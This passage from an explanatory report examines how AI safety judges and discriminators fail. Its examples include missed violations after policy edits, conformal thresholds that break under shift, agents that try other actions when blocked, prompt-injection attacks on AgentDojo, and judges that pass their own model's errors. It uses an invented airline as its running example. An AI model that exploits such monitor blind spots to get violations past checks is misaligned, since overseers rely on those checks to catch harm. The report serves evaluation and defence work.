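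The airline can restore the original limit by recalibrating on cases labelled under the new policy. This involves four jobs:

1. Relabel the old cases that the revision affects. On 1 March, refund promises made between 24 and 48 hours after purchase leave the set of violations, unless they break another rule.
2. Run the discriminator again on every remaining case. It now reads different text, so even cases with the same label may get different scores.
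3. Collect and label examples of anything newly forbidden.
4. Label a random sample of replies sent after the change, to measure the base rate and the false-alarm rate again.

In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) edited the rules given to a small classifier without retraining it. They tested 30 cases whose correct verdict changed and 30 whose verdict stayed the same. One of the classifier's two outputs chooses between "compliant" and "violation". It was right on all the unchanged cases, but it was right both before and after the edit on only 21 of the changed ones. The other output labels a case safe or unsafe. It was right on all 30 changed cases but wrongly flagged six of the unchanged ones. Error rates measured before the edits would not have predicted the first output's missed changes or the second's false alarms.

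Thresholds can also fail when no rule changes. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that fixed thresholds exceeded their error limit in 15 of 25 settings when the test cases came from later in a dataset than the calibration cases. A method that adjusts the threshold as results arrive exceeded the limit in one setting. But when the calibration and test cases came from different datasets, both methods failed in 14 of 16 runs, because the models' outputs were wrong at least 40% of the time and the limit was 10%. An adaptive threshold would also be slow to adjust at the airline, which learns about most missed promises only when it audits replies or customers claim the money.

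### A theory of certified runtime safety

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) describes what a check can guarantee if it has to allow or block an AI agent's actions before they take effect. For rules that code can test exactly, the check can stop every violation without blocking anything compliant only if each violation happens at a definite step that the check can recognise in advance. A spending cap meets this condition, but a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation does not, because the confirmation could always come later.

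When the judge can make mistakes, Ray uses conformal calibration to limit missed violations. If an agent takes several steps, the simplest method divides the limit among them. A 10% limit over ten steps leaves 1% for each, and calibrating to 1% requires at least 99 known violations. With fewer, the method can meet the limit only by blocking everything.

This happened in Ray's experiments with 23 judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers may plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Each calibration sample contained only about half of the 35 violations, and at a 5% limit on missed violations, every judge's threshold blocked everything. At a 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable requests, so a certified miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

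Ray also shows that error rates measured on a fixed set of cases can't determine how safe a complete system is, because an agent may try something else when the check blocks an action. In 949 test runs without a check, 45 attacks succeeded. With a small 3-billion-parameter judge as the check, four did, but the judge blocked 78% of the agent's proposed actions and reduced task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the check and five succeeded only with it. The airline's generator could replace a blocked promise with a different one, so the airline should also count violations in the replies customers receive.

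### From one kind of violation to another

Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a later version of Inan and colleagues' guard model, on a hand-picked set of agent actions and on AgentDojo. It flagged 85% of the violations in the hand-picked set and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable actions. On AgentDojo, it flagged only 54% of violations and wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable actions. At the airline's base rate, it would miss 30 violations a day if it performed as it did on the hand-picked set, and 92 if it performed as it did on AgentDojo.

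Both sets were small. The first had 60 actions altogether, and the second had 35 violations, so the 95% interval around its 54% runs from about 38% to 70%. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Part of it may also come from missing information. The AgentDojo cases were bare instructions, without the conversation or data around them, and some broke the rules only because an attacker had planted them. To test this, Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and text, changing only the source of the instruction. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest, so the added context usually made no difference to its scores.

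Averages can hide differences of this kind. Hu and colleagues report that Jev-Guard was 93.7% accurate across 7,033 cases. In their detailed results, it was 89.6% accurate on cases about GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but only 39.3% accurate on 107 cases about HIPAA, the US medical privacy law.

Another of their results also shows why base rates matter. Jev-Guard was 96.9% accurate at finding security flaws in 24,777 pieces of code, but only 50% accurate on matched pairs. In the larger set, 545 pieces are labeled with a type of flaw. If those are the only flawed ones, a model that called everything safe would be 97.8% accurate on that set, and exactly 50% accurate on pairs where one piece is flawed and the other is safe.

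The airline should therefore measure recall separately for each kind of violation, such as refund promises and misstatements of the fare rules. Zhang and colleagues found with SafePyramid that a discriminator can reliably detect that a reply breaks some rule but still be poor at identifying which rules it breaks.

### Errors shared by the generator and the discriminator

If the generator and the discriminator are similar models, the discriminator may accept the mistakes that the generator tends to make. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers and measured how much more often answers were correct after a model had filtered them. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems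 were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

The same bias appears when a judge checks written criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that code could verify and looked only at outputs that had failed them. On a programming benchmark, most of the 12 judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 passed its own 20 times as often, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. On IFEval, whose instructions are closer to the airline's rules, 11 of the 12 judges also favored their own failures, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. A committee of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

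A strong model's few failures may be harder to spot, whoever checks them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses this by having every model judge the same wrong answers to medical image questions, without being told which model wrote them. The models were still more likely to accept their own errors after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

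A discriminator from a different company may still make the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or had the same underlying architecture, but also when they were more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' newer tests, the average correlation between leading models' errors was about the same across companies (0.42) as within one company (0.40). The correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, but only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones.

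A different type of judge may not catch these errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to return verdicts, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the verdict models. Some of these apparent errors may have been mistakes in the human labels, since the raters disagreed on some cases.

Suppose the airline adds a second discriminator that also misses 10% of violations. The share that both miss is

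m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, both miss 1% of violations, or two a day. With a correlation of 0.56, they both miss 6%, or 12 a day. Independence isn't the only thing that matters, though. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more varied group of 11.

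The airline can measure shared errors directly by testing its discriminator on violations that its own generator wrote. Testing on violations written by people or another model could make recall look too high.

### What a reliability report should contain

A reliability report should first identify the versions of the policy, discriminator and generator that the airline tested, the threshold it used, and the dates of the replies. It should explain how the airline chose the replies, who labelled them and how often two labellers agreed. Fiedler recommends stating whether an estimate is corrected, which model's outputs supplied the error rates, and which sources of random variation the interval covers. If the airline claims a conformal guarantee, the report should also give the limit, the number of calibration violations, the population they came from and the resulting false-alarm rate.

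A reliability report should give recall separately for each kind of violation, along with the number of independent conversations used to measure it. After a policy revision, the report should give results on changed and unchanged cases, including how often the discriminator was right under both the old policy and the new one.

The table shows the main figures for the invented airline, using the weighted ten-day sample described earlier. The intervals for base rate and recall account only for uncertainty about the missed violations, the largest source of error.

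| Figure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged replies labelled | 474 of 4,740, with 180 violations | |
| Other replies labelled | 953 of 95,260, with 2 violations | |
| Base rate | 2.0% | 1.8–2.5% |
| Precision | 38% | 34–42% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.0% | 2.8–3.2% |
| Recall | 90% | 71–99% |
| Violations among replies that pass | 0.21% | 0.03–0.76% |
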